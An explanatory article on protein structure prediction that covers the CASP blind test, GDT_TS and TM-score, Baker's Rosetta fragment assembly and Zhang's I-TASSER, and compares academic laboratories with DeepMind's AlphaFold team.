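# Academic protein modelling groups and DeepMind's entry into protein structure prediction

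## The prediction problem, the blind test and the two kinds of team

Protein structure prediction means working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its chemical building blocks. Researchers have worked on it since about 1970, for most of that time in university laboratories. In 2018 DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company owned by Google, entered the field's regular blind test with a program called AlphaFold. In 2020 the second version predicted the shapes of most single proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurement does. Because university groups and a company team attempted the same problem under the same test, the two are unusually easy to compare.

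### Proteins and the trouble of measuring them

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 main kinds. Biochemists call each amino acid in the chain a residue, and the order of the residues, set by a gene, is the protein's sequence. The chain folds, usually within seconds, into a particular shape, with some stretches coiled into helices and others lying side by side in sheets. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) explains that this shape determines the protein's chemistry and therefore its function. An enzyme, for example, works because folding brings together residues that sit far apart along the chain, forming a pocket that holds only certain molecules. Many drugs work by occupying such a pocket, and a chemist who knows its shape has a much better idea of what might fit.

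Biologists measure protein shapes in three main ways. In X-ray crystallography, they crystallize the protein and work out its structure from how the crystal scatters X-rays. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze the protein and combine many electron images of it. In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), they estimate distances between atoms from how the protein behaves in a magnetic field. Each method can take months or years and may fail. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues report in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that their laboratory had X-ray data on a receptor from a single-celled organism but could not turn them into a structure for almost a decade. X-ray detectors record the strength of the scattered waves but not how the waves line up with one another, and biologists need both to work out the structure.

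A protein's sequence is cheaper to determine than its structure because a laboratory can read it off DNA. Biologists know the sequences of some 200 million proteins but had measured only roughly 200,000 structures by 2023, and this imbalance made prediction attractive.

### Predicting the structure and explaining the folding

Scientists have had reason to think prediction is possible since 1961, when the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded a small enzyme, ribonuclease, let it refold, and found that it returned to its original shape. A protein's sequence alone can therefore be enough to determine its structure, but that does not mean anyone can calculate the structure from the sequence. The phrase "the protein folding problem" has covered several different questions ever since.

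Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, separate three questions about protein folding. The first is which physical forces drive the chain into its final state. In principle a computer could simulate those forces until the chain settled, but in 2021 such simulations could fold only small proteins of ten to 80 residues from scratch. The second is how the chain folds so quickly. Cyrus Levinthal, a molecular biologist, pointed out in the 1960s that a chain has an enormous number of possible shapes. A protein of 100 residues would need about 10<sup>52</sup> years to fold if it passed through them at random, but most simple proteins take between milliseconds and seconds. The third question is the practical one of what the final shape will be. To answer it, a predictor may use any information that helps, including the known structures of related proteins.

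Answering the practical question does not necessarily answer the other two. Bouatta and colleagues therefore liken a good prediction program to a new measuring technique. Rothman compares it to Kepler's laws, which described the orbits of the planets correctly before Newton explained them. Lupas and colleagues, by contrast, regard the demand that a solution bring understanding as a matter of semantics, although they too list the folding path among the unsolved problems. The disagreement is largely about the word "solved". The blind test scores the final structure, so a group can win it without explaining how the chain folds.

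Talking of *the* structure of a protein is also somewhat idealised. Many proteins switch between shapes, and some have stretches with no fixed shape. Since most measured structures come from crystals, Bouatta and colleagues suggest that programs trained on those structures predict the shape a protein takes under conditions where it is likely to crystallise.

### The shared data

Researchers deposit measured structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), an archive that anyone may download. It holds the work of several generations of experimenters, much of it publicly funded. Separate public databases hold protein sequences, which are far more numerous.

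A predictor uses the sequence databases to build a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), a table in which each row is a related protein, often the same protein from another species, and each column is a position in the chain. Some columns hardly vary, which suggests that changes there are harmful. Some pairs of columns vary together. For example, wherever a bulky residue replaces a small one at position 12, a small residue might replace a bulky one at position 80. This suggests that the two positions touch in the folded protein, so that a change at one has to make room for a change at the other. Biologists call these linked changes co-evolution.

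The PDB helps more directly when it already contains the structure of a related protein, which the predictor can use as a template and adjust. Related proteins keep much the same fold even after their sequences have diverged so far that the relationship is hard to detect. For years, much of the field's progress came from better ways of detecting these relationships.

### How a CASP round runs

In the early 1990s several groups reported that they could deduce structures from sequences, but their methods disappointed in real use. Lupas and colleagues write that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", in which the predictors already knew the answer. John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, told Jamie Durrani of *Chemistry World* that he was shocked by "how hard it is to know whether something works". In 1994 Moult and his colleague Krzysztof Fidelis launched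 the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has taken place every two years since.

Each round depends on experimenters volunteering structures they are about to publish as targets. CASP's *Questions and Answers* lists several ways to do this, the simplest of which is to tick a box when depositing the structure in the PDB. The organisers then release the protein's sequence but nothing else about its shape. In the 2026 round, they did this from late April to the end of July, according to the CASP (2026) timetable. Research groups have traditionally had three weeks to return their models of a target, while automatic servers, which must work without human help, have had only a few days. A group may normally submit up to five models for each target.

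Independent assessors compare the models with the measured structures. They see group numbers instead of names and cannot compete in the part of the test they judge. Only groups that have described their method in an abstract can give a talk at the conference at the end of the year. The results go on a public website, and the papers appear in a special issue of the journal *Proteins*. In the 2024 round, 110 research groups from 22 countries sent in more than 128,000 submissions on 101 targets (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*).

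The organisers have traditionally sorted protein targets by how much the PDB helps in predicting them. In template-based modelling, a related structure exists, and predictors have to find it, match the two sequences position by position, and correct the places where the proteins differ. In the first CASP, predictors found it hard to produce a model that was closer to the true structure than the nearest template, and attempts to improve models with physical energy calculations seemed to make them worse. Free modelling is for targets with no usable similar structure, so predictors have to build the fold without one. In 1994 the free-modelling predictions were essentially random, and after the second round, in 1996, one assessor could report only that "failure can no longer be guaranteed".

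The border between the two categories is not sharp, because a template may exist whose sequence barely resembles the target's. The targets are also not representative of proteins in general. Bouatta and colleagues note that most of them are harder to predict than the average recently solved structure in the PDB.

### What the scores mean

CASP's main measure of accuracy is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one as well as it can and looks at one particular backbone atom, the alpha carbon, in each residue. It then counts how many of these atoms lie close to their true positions, using four limits in ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of a hydrogen atom. The score is the average of the four percentages:

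GDT_TS = (P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub> + P<sub>4</sub> + P<sub>8</sub>) / 4

Here P<sub>1</sub> is the percentage of residues within 1 Å of the right place, P<sub>2</sub> the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. The result runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the chain that the model places correctly.

An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), is the square root of the average squared distance between each predicted atom and its measured position. Lower is better. Because the distances are squared, a few large errors can dominate the result. For example, a model of a 100-residue protein might place 90 residues within half an ångström but leave a loose tail of ten residues 20 Å out of place. It would have a GDT_TS of 90 and an RMSD of about 6.3 Å. A second model, with every residue 3 Å off, would have a GDT_TS of 50 and an RMSD of 3 Å. The second model has the better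 RMSD, but most biologists would prefer the first.

Lupas and colleagues treat a GDT_TS score of about 20 as largely random. At about 50, the overall arrangement is right, with the helices and sheets present and connected in the correct order, but a chemist could not rely on the position of any given atom. At about 70, they consider the local course of the chain accurate as well. Bouatta and colleagues are stricter and take 70 to mean only a correct overall arrangement. They put correct atomic detail at about 90, including the side chains, the parts of each residue that stick out from the backbone. This can only be a rule of thumb, because the score ignores every atom except the alpha carbons. Both papers place the accuracy of experimental structures above 95. Measured structures also contain errors, so the last few points below 100 may reflect errors in the measurement as much as errors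 in the prediction.

### University laboratories and a company team

The groups that built this field were mostly academic. A university laboratory has a principal investigator, usually a professor, who must compete for new grants every few years. Doctoral students and postdocs, researchers on temporary contracts after the doctorate, do much of the daily work and are expected to leave. Brian Kuhlman joined David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington as a postdoc in 1999 and helped to design a protein with a fold unknown in nature. By the time X-ray crystallography confirmed the design, Kuhlman had left to start a research group in North Carolina. Such departures take experience out of a laboratory but also spread its methods.

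DeepMind pays its researchers salaries, and its managers can assign them to a common project and move them off it again. But it drew on some of the same people and tools as the academic groups. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the company, had heard about protein folding from fellow students at Cambridge. The project also grew partly out of the week staff had every six months to work on whatever they liked. In one such week, according to Durrani, a few of them searched for "grand challenges in biology". They then tried to train a program to play Foldit, a protein-folding video game that came from Baker's laboratory and ran on its software. John Jumper, who later led the AlphaFold work, joined in 2017 after three years at D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory that built special computers for simulating proteins, followed by a doctorate at the University of Chicago.

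Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Universities, non-profit organisations and AI companies all do it, and people entering or funding the field have to decide where the work is best done. They might care which kind of team solved protein structure prediction because it is a rare case in which academic groups and an AI company both tried and independent assessors judged the results.

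### Dates, 1994 to 2026

- **1994:** Moult and Fidelis launch CASP.
- **1998:** Baker's laboratory enters CASP for the first time, with its program Rosetta.
- **2010:** Hassabis and others found DeepMind. Google buys it in 2014.
- **2016:** DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and by Hassabis's account the protein project begins almost at once.
- **2018:** AlphaFold 1 comes first at CASP13.
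- **2020:** AlphaFold 2 comes close to experimental accuracy for most single proteins at CASP14.
- **2021:** DeepMind publishes its method and code, and Baker's laboratory publishes RoseTTAFold, a program that uses related ideas.
- **2022:** DeepMind extends its public database to more than 200 million predicted structures. Predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, improve greatly at CASP15.
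- **2024:** DeepMind announces AlphaFold 3. Baker, Hassabis and Jumper share the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The results of CASP16 suggest to the organisers of CASP that performance has reached a plateau in some key areas.
- **2025:** The US National Institutes of Health does not renew CASP's grant, and Google DeepMind provides interim funding.
- **2026:** DeepMind dissolves its dedicated AlphaFold team, as Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* recounts. CASP17 holds its conference in Rome. A joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin takes several first places, among them one for single proteins, according to Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a news report based on information from the centre.

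## Rosetta: fragment assembly and a code base shared by many laboratories

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington originally developed Rosetta as a computer model to compare with its experiments on how very small proteins fold. Simons, Kooperberg and colleagues (1997) described the first version in *Assembly of Protein Tertiary Structures from Fragments with Similar Local Sequences*. They thought such methods were unlikely to be useful for predicting the structures of any but the smallest proteins "for quite some time". The group still entered Rosetta in CASP a year later, and it stayed among the leading programs for proteins without a template for most of the next two decades.

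Rosetta was based on the idea that each short stretch of a protein chain can take only a few local shapes, and that contacts between distant stretches hold one combination of these shapes in place. If so, a program can copy the local shapes from known structures and only has to search for the right combination. Simons and colleagues took their inspiration from James Bowie and David Eisenberg, who had assembled small helical proteins from fragments in 1994.

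### How fragments shrink the search

A protein's backbone bends mainly by rotating about two bonds in each residue, and the angles of these rotations, called torsion angles, determine the chain's path. If, as a crude simplification, each residue could take only three combinations of angles, a chain of 100 residues would have 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, possible shapes. As Levinthal had pointed out, that is far too many to try one by one.

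The chain, without its last residue, can be divided into eleven stretches of nine residues. With three states per residue, each stretch has 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 possible arrangements. The 1997 program allowed 25 per stretch, all taken from known proteins with a similar sequence over those nine positions. That leaves 25<sup>11</sup> combinations, about 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>, which is nearly 10<sup>32</sup> times fewer than if every arrangement were allowed.

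The real program has more freedom than this, because its stretches overlap and may begin at any residue. Gront, Kulp and colleagues (2011), in *Generalized Fragment Picking in Rosetta*, count 2,400 sets of torsion angles for each residue in the larger fragment libraries of later versions. Fragments therefore narrow the search by tying the angles of neighbouring residues together, in combinations that occur in real proteins, rather than by offering each residue fewer angles.

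Most of the candidate fragments are nevertheless wrong. When Simons and colleagues checked their choices on ten proteins of known structure, about 21% of the fragments matched the true local shape to within 1 Å, compared with 8% when they picked fragments to fit a random sequence. If one candidate in five is good, a random draw gets all eleven stretches right about once in 5<sup>11</sup> tries, or 49 million. For a chain twice as long, the figure is 5<sup>22</sup>, about 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>. The search therefore has to be guided, and longer chains need better guidance. Errors also accumulate along the chain, since a slightly wrong angle near the middle moves everything beyond it out of place.

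### From a sequence to a set of models

Rohl, Strauss and colleagues (2004), in *Protein Structure Prediction Using Rosetta*, set out the mature algorithm, which uses fragments of nine and of three residues. To choose the nine-residue fragments, the program slides a window along the target sequence and compares it with every window of the same length in a library of known structures. The distance between two windows is

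D = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>a</sub> | S(a,i) − X(a,i) |

Here S(a,i) is how often amino acid *a* occurs at position *i* among the target's relatives, and X(a,i) is the same frequency for the protein of known structure. The program also checks whether the fragment agrees with separate predictions of where the helices and strands lie. It keeps the best 200 fragments for each nine-residue window, then does the same for three-residue windows. The laboratory chose nine because it had found that, among lengths below 15, this length gave the strongest link between sequence and local shape.

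Assembly starts from a fully stretched chain. The program picks a window at random, picks one of its 25 best nine-residue fragments at random, and copies that fragment's torsion angles into the chain. It then computes a score E for the new shape, with lower scores being better, and decides whether to keep the move by the Metropolis rule, which physicists introduced in 1953:

P(accept) = min(1, e<sup>−ΔE/T</sup>)

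ΔE is the change in score and T is a "temperature", a setting with no direct physical meaning. The program always keeps a move that lowers the score and sometimes keeps one that raises it. In the 1997 version, T fell from 2,500 to 10 over 10,000 attempted moves, so a move that raised the score by 50 points had a 98% chance of being accepted at the start and less than 1% at the end. Accepting some moves that raise the score is necessary because the route from one compact arrangement to a better one often leads through something worse, and a program that accepted only improvements would stop at the first arrangement that no single move could improve.

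A run in the 2004 version attempts 28,000 nine-residue insertions. At first the score counts only overlaps between atoms, and the program adds terms for strand pairing and compactness in stages. It then attempts 8,000 three-residue insertions, choosing fragments that hardly move the rest of the chain. Each run produces one model. The program repeats the run many times from different random starting points, groups the models into clusters of similar shapes, and returns the centres of the largest clusters. The reasoning is that a shape that many independent runs reach probably lies in a broad valley of the energy landscape. The score was not good enough to simply choose the best-scoring model.

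### What the score measured

The original score was a set of statistics about known proteins. Simons and colleagues derived it from Bayes' theorem:

P(structure | sequence) ∝ P(structure) × P(sequence | structure)

The first factor on the right is how protein-like a shape is, whatever its sequence. In 1997 this was zero if any atoms overlapped and otherwise proportional to e<sup>−R²</sup>, where R, the radius of gyration, measures how spread out the chain is. The second factor is how well the particular residues suit the shape, and the group estimated it by counting how often each pair of residue types lies at each distance in the PDB. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

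E = R² − Σ<sub>i&lt;j</sub> ln [ P(r<sub>ij</sub> | a<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>) / P(r<sub>ij</sub>) ]

where r<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between residues *i* and *j*, and a<sub>i</sub> and a<sub>j</sub> are their types. Two water-repelling residues, for example, often sit close together in the core of a protein, so a model that puts them close together gets a lower score.

This formula does not favour strands that lie side by side in a sheet, which hurt the results. In 100 runs on a 43-residue helical piece of a bacterial protein called protein A, 77 models came within 5 Å RMSD of the true structure. For calbindin, also helical but 76 residues long, two did. For protein G, which contains a sheet, none came within 6 Å. The score and the choice of fragments evidently both contributed to the protein A result. In control runs, the number of models within 5 Å fell to eight when the group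 scrambled the sequence used in the score, to nine when it chose fragments at random, and to one when it did both.

To test the search and the fragments separately from the score, Simons and colleagues replaced the score with the distances in the true structure. The program then came within 0.9 Å of the true structure for one small helical protein but no closer than 4.6 Å for protein G, so the search and the fragments also limited accuracy. The ordinary score was a bigger problem, because about three minutes of computing was enough to produce a wrong structure that scored better than the right one.

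The version entered in CASP in 1998 had additional terms for packing helices against strands and for assembling strands into sheets (Simons and Bonneau, 1999). Simons, Strauss and Baker (2001), in *Prospects for ab initio Protein Structural Genomics*, then tested the method on 172 proteins, making 1,000 models of each and excluding the target's relatives from the fragment library.

| Length in residues | Proteins tested | At least one of 1,000 models within 7 Å | One of the top five cluster centres within 7 Å | One of the top five cluster centres within 5 Å |
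|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 14 |
| 50 to 100 | 127 | 93 | 46 | 18 |
| 100 to 150 | 15 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Neighbouring alpha carbons are only about 3.8 Å apart, so a model with an error of 7 Å is an outline at best. The table also shows a large loss at the selection stage, since for medium-sized proteins the program made a passable model twice as often as it selected one. The group still found a use for rough models by searching the PDB for the structure most similar to each of the top ten cluster centres. For nine of the 15 longest proteins, this search found at least one genuine structural relative of the target. It also found many false ones, and the group thought the procedure was better at narrowing the possibilities than at identifying the right family.

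Blind tests gave similar results. In the 1998 round, the group predicted a 99-residue segment of one protein to 6.4 Å. In the next round, it submitted models for 21 domains (parts of a protein that fold as a unit) of under 300 residues. For 16 of them, it predicted a segment of more than 50 residues to within 6.5 Å, according to Bonneau, Tsai and colleagues (2001) in *Rosetta in CASP4*. They judged these predictions considerably more accurate and consistent than earlier ones made without templates.

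### All-atom refinement and target T0281

During fragment assembly, Rosetta represents each side chain as a single point. This makes the search faster, but it leaves out the way side chains interlock in a protein's core. To get closer to the true structure, the group added a second stage that includes every atom and uses a more physical energy. One of its main terms describes the contact between two atoms at distance d whose radii add up to r:

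E = ε [ (r/d)<sup>12</sup> − 2(r/d)<sup>6</sup> ]

This has its minimum, −ε, when the atoms just touch, and it rises very steeply when they overlap. Rosetta replaces the steepest part with a straight line, because it allows each side chain only a fixed set of positions and a trivial clash would otherwise give a good model a very high energy. Other terms cover hydrogen bonds, the energy needed to remove an atom from water, and the torsion angles that each amino acid usually takes. In each refinement move, the program changes a few backbone angles slightly, chooses new positions for the side chains, moves to the nearest energy minimum, and applies the Metropolis rule again.

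The low-energy region around the true structure is narrow. A small shift of the backbone is enough to stop the side chains fitting together, so refinement succeeds only if fragment assembly has already come close to that structure. In *Toward High-Resolution de Novo Structure Prediction for Small Proteins*, Bradley, Misura and Baker (2005) sometimes overcame this problem by also folding the target's relatives. These proteins share the target's fold but have different sequences, so the program makes different errors on them. The group placed the target's sequence on the models of its relatives and refined the whole collection.

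They first tried this in the 2004 CASP round on T0281, a 70-residue protein from a heat-loving bacterium. Working from the target's own sequence, Rosetta put helices on both sides of a sheet. The sequences of some relatives gave models with all the helices on one side, which was correct. The target had several water-repelling residues on the exposed face of the sheet, where its relatives had water-attracting ones, and this may have caused the error. The group's first-choice submission came from a relative's sequence and had an RMSD of 1.6 Å from the crystal structure. Bradley and colleagues called it "perhaps the most accurate" blind prediction of its kind in CASP's history. The Baker Lab's page *High-resolution Protein Prediction* describes it as the first to come close to atomic resolution.

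Such results were rare. Bradley and colleagues repeated the procedure on 16 proteins of 49 to 88 residues, all with many known relatives. For five of them, none longer than 74 residues, the lowest-energy model was within 1.5 Å. For eight more, at least one of the leading models had roughly the right fold. The other three failed, including a 59-residue domain made of strands, which the program missed by about 11 Å. Each prediction took around 150 days of processor time, and they expected large proteins to need orders of magnitude more.

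Most of the failures now occurred because the program never reached the true structure, not because it scored structures badly. When the group refined the true structure with the same energy function, its energy was usually lower than that of the wrong models, so the program would have ranked it above them. *Sampling Bottlenecks in De novo Protein Structure Prediction* (Kim, Blum and colleagues, 2009) confirmed that sampling was the main obstacle and added that for larger and more complex proteins the program "virtually never" reached the true structure.

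More computing power alone was not enough to solve prediction. Tyka (2012) presented a search method that could run on up to 128,000 processor cores, and the stronger search exposed previously hidden flaws in the energy function. A weak search can hide such flaws because it never finds the incorrect structures that score better than the correct one. The group therefore had to keep improving both the search and the energy function, and progress on one tended to reveal shortcomings in the other.

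### Volunteers, players and shared code

The public supplied much of the laboratory's computing power. In October 2005, three weeks after the T0281 paper appeared, the laboratory launched Rosetta@home, which runs Rosetta on computers that volunteers lend over the internet. Fragment assembly suits this setup because each run is independent, so the computers don't need to exchange data with one another. In September 2020 the project had about 55,000 active computers, which together performed about 488 trillion operations a second. Split evenly among that many machines, 150 processor-days of work comes to about four minutes each. The project has since shrunk to about 23,000 computers, though more than 1.3 million people have joined it over the years.

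In 2008, the university's Center for Game Science and its biochemistry department released Foldit, a video game that DeepMind's staff later tried to automate. Volunteers reshape proteins themselves, and researchers examine the highest-scoring results. A player who notices a helix on the wrong side of a sheet can move it across, whereas Rosetta's random insertions might take a very long time to do the same.

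The work had the usual academic funding. The 1997 paper acknowledges a federal training grant for Simons, the first author, grants from the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, and two young investigator awards to Baker. By 2005 Baker also had support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation that funds selected scientists for years at a time instead of project by project. The teams behind individual papers were small, with four authors on the 1997 paper and three on the T0281 paper.

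But many more people worked on Rosetta than these author lists suggest, many of them elsewhere. Charlie Strauss, a co-author of the 2001 test, was at Los Alamos National Laboratory and was still contributing ten years later. Philip Bradley, who led the work on T0281, had moved to the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center by 2009 and continued to publish on Rosetta with Baker. RosettaCommons, an association of laboratories, formalises this arrangement. Its members develop the code together, and it is free for academic and non-profit users. A postdoc who leaves to start a new group can therefore keep improving Rosetta, when the group might otherwise have had to write its own program.

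Shared code needs maintenance, which seldom produces striking results. The old fragment-picking program, written in Fortran, could not easily use new kinds of information such as NMR measurements. Gront and colleagues, whose affiliations included institutions in Warsaw, Los Alamos, Toronto and Seattle, replaced it with a modular one. For ordinary prediction, they reported only that the new fragments were at least as good as the old, but laboratories could now adapt the program to problems its developers had not anticipated.

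The ranking of Baker's own entries in CASP is a poor measure of how much the field relied on Rosetta, because competitors used it too. Rosetta did best in free modelling in the 2016 round, by which time Baker's group was also using contacts inferred from co-evolution. More than a dozen other groups relied on the software in that round, according to *Enhancing fragment-based protein structure prediction by customising fragment cardinality*. Two years later, in the round that DeepMind entered, Rosetta came fifth but contributed to the predictions of over 20 groups.

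### Designing new proteins

Laboratories soon used the same methods to work out how two proteins fit together, to fill gaps in models built from templates, and to determine structures from NMR data too sparse to do so alone. Rohl and colleagues note that when such data guided the search, Rosetta's models were often within 2 to 3 Å of the true structure over an entire protein.

The most important of these tasks was design, the reverse of prediction, in which the designer chooses a shape and looks for a sequence that will fold into it. Brian Kuhlman raised the idea when interviewing for a place in Baker's laboratory in the late 1990s, and within months of arriving he had a program that could propose a sequence for a given backbone. Inventing a backbone that no known protein has was harder. The group combined the new program with Rosetta's structure prediction to do this, and produced the design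 for Top7, a protein of 93 residues. Gautam Dantas, another member of the laboratory, led the work to produce Top7 in bacteria for crystallography, which confirmed the design.

Rosetta succeeded in designing a protein of that length, although it could rarely predict the structure of a natural one, because a designer starts from the intended shape and does not have to search for it. The designer can also choose a sequence that suits the shape unusually well, while a predictor has to work with the sequence that evolved. Design therefore relied heavily on the all-atom energy function, which was by then the stronger part of the method, and much less on the search.

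Top7 folded but had no other function. In 2008 the group designed modestly active enzymes for a reaction on a molecule not found in nature. Neil King, a former postdoc of Baker's who also works at the University of Washington, designed protein particles that became the basis of a Covid-19 vaccine, which South Korea approved in 2022. More recent designs come from neural networks such as RFdiffusion, which the laboratory built on RoseTTAFold, its successor to Rosetta for prediction. Baker told Durrani that designers can now describe little more than the function they want and have the network build a protein around it. Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design rather than prediction.

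## I-TASSER: template recombination by one laboratory and its public server

Rosetta was built for proteins without a template, but a large fraction of proteins whose structures have not been measured have at least a distant relative in the PDB. Yang Zhang's laboratory built I-TASSER ("iterative threading assembly refinement") to make better use of those relatives. The program cuts several known structures into pieces and reassembles them into a new model. Zhang developed it at the University of Kansas from TASSER, an earlier program he wrote with Jeffrey Skolnick. The laboratory later moved to Michigan and then to Singapore. The automatic version ranked first among servers in six of the seven CASP rounds from 2006 to 2018.

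### Finding templates by threading

In threading, a program lays the target's sequence along one known structure after another and scores the fit. Zhang (2007), in *Template-based modeling and free modeling by I-TASSER in CASP7*, gives the score for matching position *i* of the target to position *j* of a template as

Score(i,j) = Σ<sub>k</sub> F(i,k) P(j,k) + c<sub>1</sub> δ(i,j) + c<sub>2</sub>

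F(i,k) is how often amino acid *k* occurs at position *i* among the target's relatives. P(j,k) is positive if the template's relatives have that amino acid at position *j* more often than expected by chance, and negative if less often. The term δ is 1 if the helix or strand predicted for the target matches the one in the template, and 0 otherwise. The constants c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> came from trial and error. A standard alignment algorithm then finds the pairing of positions with the highest total, after subtracting a penalty for each gap.

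Because the score compares two families instead of two single sequences, it can detect a template whose sequence hardly resembles the target's. I-TASSER ran four variants of the method and judged each match by its Z-score, the number of standard deviations it scored above the average match. A target counted as easy if at least two variants found a match above 8, and as hard if none found one above 7.

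### Reassembling the pieces

I-TASSER cuts out the stretches of a template that align with the target without gaps. These pieces can be much longer than Rosetta's fragments, and they come from proteins that may share the target's whole fold. The program moves each piece as a rigid body and builds the missing stretches on a grid of points 0.87 Å apart. To save time, it represents each residue by two points, the alpha carbon and the centre of the side chain.

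The program also uses the templates to work out how the pieces should fit together. For an easy target, it records which pairs of residues touch in at least 20% of the top 20 templates. For a hard target, it uses 50 templates and a threshold of 10%. It collects likely distances between residues in a similar way, and adds all of these restraints to a statistical energy derived from the PDB. Zhang found that restraints pooled from several templates were usually more accurate than those from any single one. A model can therefore be better than every template it was built from, for instance if one template has the right core and another the right tail.

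### Why several temperatures help

Like Rosetta, I-TASSER looks for low-energy arrangements with the Metropolis rule, but it uses replica exchange, which runs many copies of the simulation at once, each at its own temperature. Suppose reaching a better arrangement means passing through a shape whose energy is 10 units higher. At a temperature of 1, the chance of accepting that move is e<sup>−10</sup>, or about one in 22,000. At a temperature of 5, it is e<sup>−2</sup>, or about one in seven. A hot copy therefore crosses such barriers easily but also easily leaves good shapes, while a cold copy settles into the best shape nearby and seldom gets out.

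Every so often, the program proposes that two copies exchange shapes. In the standard version of the method, which Zhang modified, the exchange goes ahead with probability

P(swap) = min(1, e<sup>(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)(E₁ − E₂)</sup>)

where T<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>1</sub> are the temperature and energy of the colder copy. If the hotter copy has found a shape with lower energy, they always swap. If its shape is 2 units worse and the temperatures are 1 and 2, they swap 37% of the time. Promising shapes thus move down to the cold copies, which refine them, while trapped shapes move up to temperatures at which they can escape. Rosetta's independent runs could not help one another in this way.

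### Clustering and a second round

The program next groups similar shapes from the cold copies into clusters and averages the coordinates within each cluster. Averaging cancels some random errors but also produces impossible geometry. For example, if a loop points left in half the shapes and right in the other half, the averaged loop may run straight through the middle of the protein.

I-TASSER therefore repeats the assembly, starting from the averaged structures. In early tests, refolding a protein from its previous model produced essentially the same model. The version entered in CASP7 also searches the PDB for structures that resemble the averages and takes further restraints from them, so the second round can use proteins that threading missed. The lowest-energy shapes become the final models, and separate programs fill in the remaining atoms.

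### How far the models improved on their templates

Zhang measured the improvement with the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1:

TM = (1/L) Σ<sub>i</sub> 1 / [1 + (d<sub>i</sub>/d<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup>]

L is the protein's length, d<sub>i</sub> is the error in the position of residue *i*, and d<sub>0</sub> is a distance that grows with L so that scores for short and long proteins are comparable. For a protein of 100 residues, d<sub>0</sub> is about 3.7 Å, and a residue with that error counts half as much as one placed perfectly. Unrelated structures score about 0.17 or less, while a score above 0.5 usually means the same overall fold.

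Across the 105 template-based domains in CASP7, the best templates that I-TASSER's threading found for each domain had an average TM-score of 0.659, and the server's first-choice models averaged 0.729. Part of the gain came from filling in missing residues, but the error within the aligned regions also fell, from 5.0 to 4.0 Å.

For the 19 domains without a good template, the average rose only from 0.211 to 0.302, although the program found the right fold for seven of them. One was T0382, a bacterial protein made of six helices. The five leading templates all had the helices, but in the wrong arrangement, and the closest was 9.3 Å from the true structure. Only 37 of the 148 inferred contacts were correct. Even so, the reassembled model came within 3.6 Å of the true structure, presumably because the correct contacts could all be satisfied together while the wrong ones conflicted with one another.

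Such successes were exceptions. Across all targets, the TM-scores of the server's models correlated with those of their templates at 0.95, so the quality of a prediction still depended mostly on what was already in the PDB. None of the models for the 19 hard domains had an error below 2 Å.

### A small laboratory with an automatic method

Zhang was the sole author of the CASP7 paper and ran the calculations on university computing clusters in Kansas, partly with a start-up grant from the university. Because computing power was limited, the server cut short most of its simulations of hard targets. A longer run on T0382 raised the TM-score from 0.54 to 0.66. *Structure prediction for CASP7 targets using extensive all-atom refinement with Rosetta@home* (2007) reports that Baker's laboratory could refine most of its targets in full atomic detail because it had the volunteers' computers. In *Assessment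 of CASP7 structure predictions for template free targets*, Jauch, Hock and colleagues (2007) judged Baker's group best overall in free modelling, but also singled out Zhang's two entries for doing notably well without exceptionally large computing resources. In the Zhang group's own comparison on small proteins, Wu (2007) found I-TASSER either much better than Rosetta and another program, or about as good in less computing time.

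Zhang's second CASP7 entry allowed human intervention, which raised the average TM-score only slightly, from the server's 0.664 to 0.679. Zhang divided some proteins into domains by eye, gave the program more time, and borrowed templates from other groups' servers for hard targets. The borrowed templates sometimes made the models worse. For one protein, I-TASSER's own threading had found the right template but with low confidence, and adding worse templates from other servers raised the error from 5.8 to 8.5 Å.

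The group remained fairly small even as it grew. *Template-based protein structure prediction in CASP11 and retrospect of I-TASSER*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, has ten authors, all at Michigan, whereas laboratories in several cities developed Rosetta together. The Michigan laboratory could change any stage of I-TASSER without other groups' agreement, but it had to do most of the work itself.

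### The public server

Automation allowed biologists with no experience of modelling to use the method. They submitted a sequence through a website and received up to five models by email, typically after five to ten hours for a protein of 200 residues. The server opened in November 2006. Zhang (2008), in *I-TASSER server for protein 3D structure prediction*, counted thousands of requests from more than 35 countries, and many users wanted to know how far they could trust the results. Zhang's answer was a confidence score:

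C = ln [ (M/M<sub>tot</sub>) × (1/⟨RMSD⟩) × Π<sub>i</sub> Z(i)/Z<sub>0</sub>(i) ]

The first factor is the share of simulated shapes that fall into the model's cluster, and ⟨RMSD⟩ is their average distance from the cluster's centre. The last factor compares the best threading score from each of the four variants with that variant's threshold for a good template. Confidence is therefore high when the simulations converge and the templates are good. On 500 test proteins, the correlation between C and the true TM-score was 0.91. Treating models with C above −1.5 as having the right fold gave a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 9%.

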